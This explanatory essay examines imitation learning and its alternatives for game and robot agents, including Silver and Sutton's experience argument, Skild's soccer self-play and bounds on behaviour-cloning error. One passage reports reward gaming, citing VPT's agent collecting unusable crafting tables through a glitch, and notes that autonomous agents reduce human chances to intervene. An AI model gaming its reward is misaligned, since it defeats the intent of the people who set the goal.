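One of Silver and Sutton's main examples also shows how useful human data can be at the start. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but Go has exact rules and a clear winner. Silver and Sutton concede that agents trained in such simulations did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world.

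Published replies to the essay range from hostile to friendly. In *Entry #3*, Sans accuses it of dismissing profound challenges and using highly speculative terminology. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) agrees with the essay's direction, arguing that "static datasets describe the past".

The most serious difficulty is probably the reward, because an agent may find a way to score well without doing what anyone wanted, as VPT's agent did when it collected unusable crafting tables through a glitch. Silver and Sutton answer that users' complaints can gradually correct a bad reward, but admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. This works only for mistakes that people notice and can undo, and a robot learning by trial and error in a kitchen could hurt someone before anyone complains.

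They also acknowledge that autonomous agents give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that moving away from human data may make AI systems harder to interpret. An imitating agent can also do harm, but at least its training encourages it to act as people do.

### Robots that learn football from themselves

The robotics company Skild AI has tried self-play, an alternative to imitation, on a physical skill. Takahashi (2026), in *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer*, reports that the company's S1 model learned the game in simulation by playing against recent versions of itself, with scoring as its only objective. It learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball, tackle and get up after a fall, and it began to pass in early games with four players.

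Skild argues that models like S1 are limited to human capability because they first train on human data, and that self-play can take robots far beyond that level. The football result shows that a robot model can learn difficult movements without a demonstration of each one, but it doesn't yet show that robots can exceed human capability, since people can also dribble and tackle.

The self-play stage used no human demonstrations, but the model had already learned from people, so the experiment also doesn't test learning without imitation. Outsiders can't tell how much that earlier learning contributed. According to DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1*, Skild launched the model in August 2026 without a technical report and has not published its total hours of pretraining.

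Football suits self-play unusually well because the score is unambiguous and the opponent improves along with the agent. Folding a shirt involves no opponent, and someone would have to define what counts as well folded.

### What the recording doesn't show

A player's actions often depend on things that aren't on the screen. Suppose a player reaches a fork, remembers that the left corridor is a dead end, and goes right. Another player, who started elsewhere, remembers that the right corridor is a dead end and goes left. A policy that receives only the current frame learns to turn either way with equal probability.

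When an agent chooses a turn at random, its next steps may be worse than the turn itself. Players in the recordings usually had a reason for entering a corridor, so the policy learns to keep walking without hesitating after any turn, including one it chose at random. Nothing in training corrects this, because behaviour cloning has no stage where the agent sees where its own choices lead.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show how costly such gaps can be. They study the case in which no available policy can match the expert exactly, for instance because the expert uses the whole history and the policy doesn't. Let ε² measure how far the best available policy's runs are from the expert's, with 0 meaning identical. Ordinary behaviour cloning may then settle on a policy whose distance is about

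ε² × T

for a task of T steps, until the distance approaches its maximum. If ε² is 0.0001 and T is 1,200 (one minute of play at 20 steps a second), the result is about 0.12, ignoring constant factors. Every method that adds up a loss for each step has this weakness in the worst case. Other methods avoid it in theory, but they take too much computation to be practical.

More history or a written instruction can reduce the gap by giving the policy some of the information the player had. NitroGen takes one frame as input and has no memory, so it is more exposed to the problem than Open-P2P's policy, which gets ten seconds of history and an instruction.

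### When errors grow with the length of a task

The older bound of εT² suggests that long tasks are hopeless for behaviour cloning unless its error rate is tiny. Foster and colleagues prove a much better bound for policies trained with the usual logarithmic loss. With high probability, the reward that the agent loses relative to the expert is at most

8R × log(2N/δ) / n

Here R is the most reward that one run can earn, N is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of recordings and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The length of the task, T, doesn't appear in the formula. With a million candidates and a δ of 5%, the logarithm is about 17.5. After 14,000 recordings, the agent loses at most 1% of R, however long a run lasts.

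Roughly, a longer task gives the agent more chances to make mistakes, but a longer recording contains more examples. If the agent can earn one point at every step, the maximum score R equals the number of steps T, and the loss grows in proportion to T rather than T squared.

The proof assumes that one of the candidates matches the expert exactly, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, which people don't. For experts whose choices vary, the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of T. The horizon-free result also depends on using the same network at every step, as nearly all game agents do.

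The formula can't predict a real agent's score either. For a network with 500 million 16-bit parameters, the natural logarithm of the number of possible settings is about 5.5 billion. With fewer than 44 billion recordings, the formula would guarantee nothing about the agent's score.

Foster and colleagues also tested imitating agents on an Atari shooter and a simulated walking robot, and found that longer runs didn't make the agents do worse relative to the expert. In both cases, though, the expert was another trained agent, which is easier to copy than a person.

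This theory doesn't carry over to actions that can take any value. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that it relies on the policy choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time. A policy can learn to press W when the expert does, but if the expert pushes a joystick to 0.7312, the policy may get within a thousandth of that and still never match it.

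In some specially constructed control problems, small differences between the imitator's actions and the expert's grow by at least 5% per step, up to a fixed limit. At 5%, an error that stays below the limit is about 130 times as large after 100 steps, or five seconds at 20 steps a second, and about 17,000 times as large after 200 steps. This happens even though the expert is smooth and predictable and the system recovers from disturbances if left alone.

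The learner doesn't know how the system responds, because the recordings fit two possible systems. A correction that steadies one destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert.

The result holds for simple policies, which react smoothly to the current state and add the same amount of randomness everywhere. More complex policies can avoid the exponential growth, and so can simple ones if the recordings cover enough variations around the expert's path. If the system is unstable by itself, like a robot that falls over unless it keeps correcting its balance, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid this growth in the worst case.

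Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices help. One is to predict a sequence of actions and carry it out without taking new observations along the way. In a stable system, this interrupts the loop in which each wrong reaction causes the next. The other is to disturb the expert's actions slightly while recording, so that the data show how to recover. On a simulated running robot, adding these disturbances worked about as well as more elaborate methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

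Nobody can add disturbances to old gameplay videos, although clumsy players and laggy connections supply some. The theory bears on the main kinds of control as follows:

| Control | Actions | What the theory suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard and gamepad buttons | Separate choices | Errors need not grow quickly, if the policy can represent the player's behaviour |
| Mouse or joystick sorted into bins, as in VPT | Rounded | Rounding errors can still grow exponentially in the worst case |
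| Exact joystick positions, as in NitroGen | Continuous | Simple policies are at risk; sequences of actions and more complex randomness can help |
| Robot arm that receives target positions | Continuous, steadied by a built-in controller | Sequences of actions prevent exponential growth |
| Robot that has to balance by itself | Continuous and unstable | Ordinary demonstrations may not be enough; disturbed ones help |

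These are worst cases, and in most games a player can recover from mistakes. A character usually stops when the player lets go of the stick, so a small steering error rarely ruins the next five seconds of play.

### Copying a route from 15 recordings

Critics and supporters of imitation often assume it needs enormous amounts of data. Microsoft researchers have tried to reduce the amount by making the player's intention explicit. Their predictive inverse dynamics model first predicts what the player will see next, then infers which action leads there. The model acts during live play, so it can't use real later frames as VPT's labeller does.

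Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*, calculate the possible gain. With s for the current situation, s′ for the future one and a for the action, it is

Δ = E[ Var( E[a | s, s′] ) ]

Δ is the part of the variation in players' actions that information about the future would explain. Suppose half the players at a fork push the stick fully left (−1) and half fully right (+1). A policy that outputs one number does best with 0, and its average squared error is 1. If it is also given the next frame, it can output −1 when that frame shows the left corridor and +1 when it shows the right. Its error is then 0, so Δ is 1.

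Wrong predictions reduce this gain, but the method keeps its advantage roughly as long as the error they add stays below Δ. The proof covers only policies that output a single estimate. Agents such as those in Open-P2P output probabilities, so they don't have to average left and right, but Schäfer and colleagues expect the advantage to extend to them.

In four simple 2D navigation tasks, behaviour cloning needed about three times as many demonstrations as the new method on average, and up to five times as many. The researchers then tested both methods in the practice level of Bleeding Edge, where the agent had to follow one route of about 36 seconds past 11 milestones. With 15 demonstrations, the new method reached 87% of the milestones on average, while behaviour cloning needed 25 to reach 81%.

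Fifteen demonstrations of 36 seconds total nine minutes of play, and 25 total 15 minutes. The method therefore saved six minutes of recording, worth $2 at the rate OpenAI paid its Minecraft players. A similar saving on thousands of hours would be valuable, but the experiment didn't test the method at that scale.

The task was also narrower than "predicting the future" suggests. In the 3D test, the predictor looked up what one recorded player had seen at the next time step, so the agent was following a recorded run. It controlled only movement and the camera. But the agent did more than replay the player's inputs. Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* reports that a plain replay soon fails because of network delays, while the agent corrects for them.

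According to Microsoft's *PIDM* project page, its agents can mimic complex play "from as few as 10 demonstrations". The published Bleeding Edge test used 5, 15, 20, 25 and 30 demonstrations, so that figure must come from other work. Even if ten recordings are enough to teach an agent one route, a different level would need new ones.

Some robot models now learn a new task from even less data. DataNorth reports that Generalist's GEN-1.5 needs a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. But such a model has already trained on a large collection of other data, which isn't included in the number of demonstrations.

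### General models that can already play

Another argument against collecting recordings is that some general models now play Minecraft fairly well without a separate imitation stage. On the OpenHA tasks, Gemini 4 Argon did better than Game-TARS, which had trained on thousands of hours of recorded play.

These results weaken de Witte's claim that language models are poor at space and motion. They don't prove that recordings are unnecessary, since the models may have trained on gameplay as well as on the many web pages about Minecraft. A new game with unfamiliar rules would be a harder test.

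A large general model is also probably too slow to choose an action every 50 milliseconds, as Open-P2P's policy does. A developer could instead let the large model play slowly, log its actions and train a small, fast policy on the successful attempts. Liu and colleagues similarly trained on scripted play, but their language model wrote the scripts instead of playing.

This would still be imitation learning, but the demonstrator would be a program, and every recording would include exact inputs and a known goal. Recordings of people would remain useful for games that the large model can't play, and for agents meant to behave like a person.
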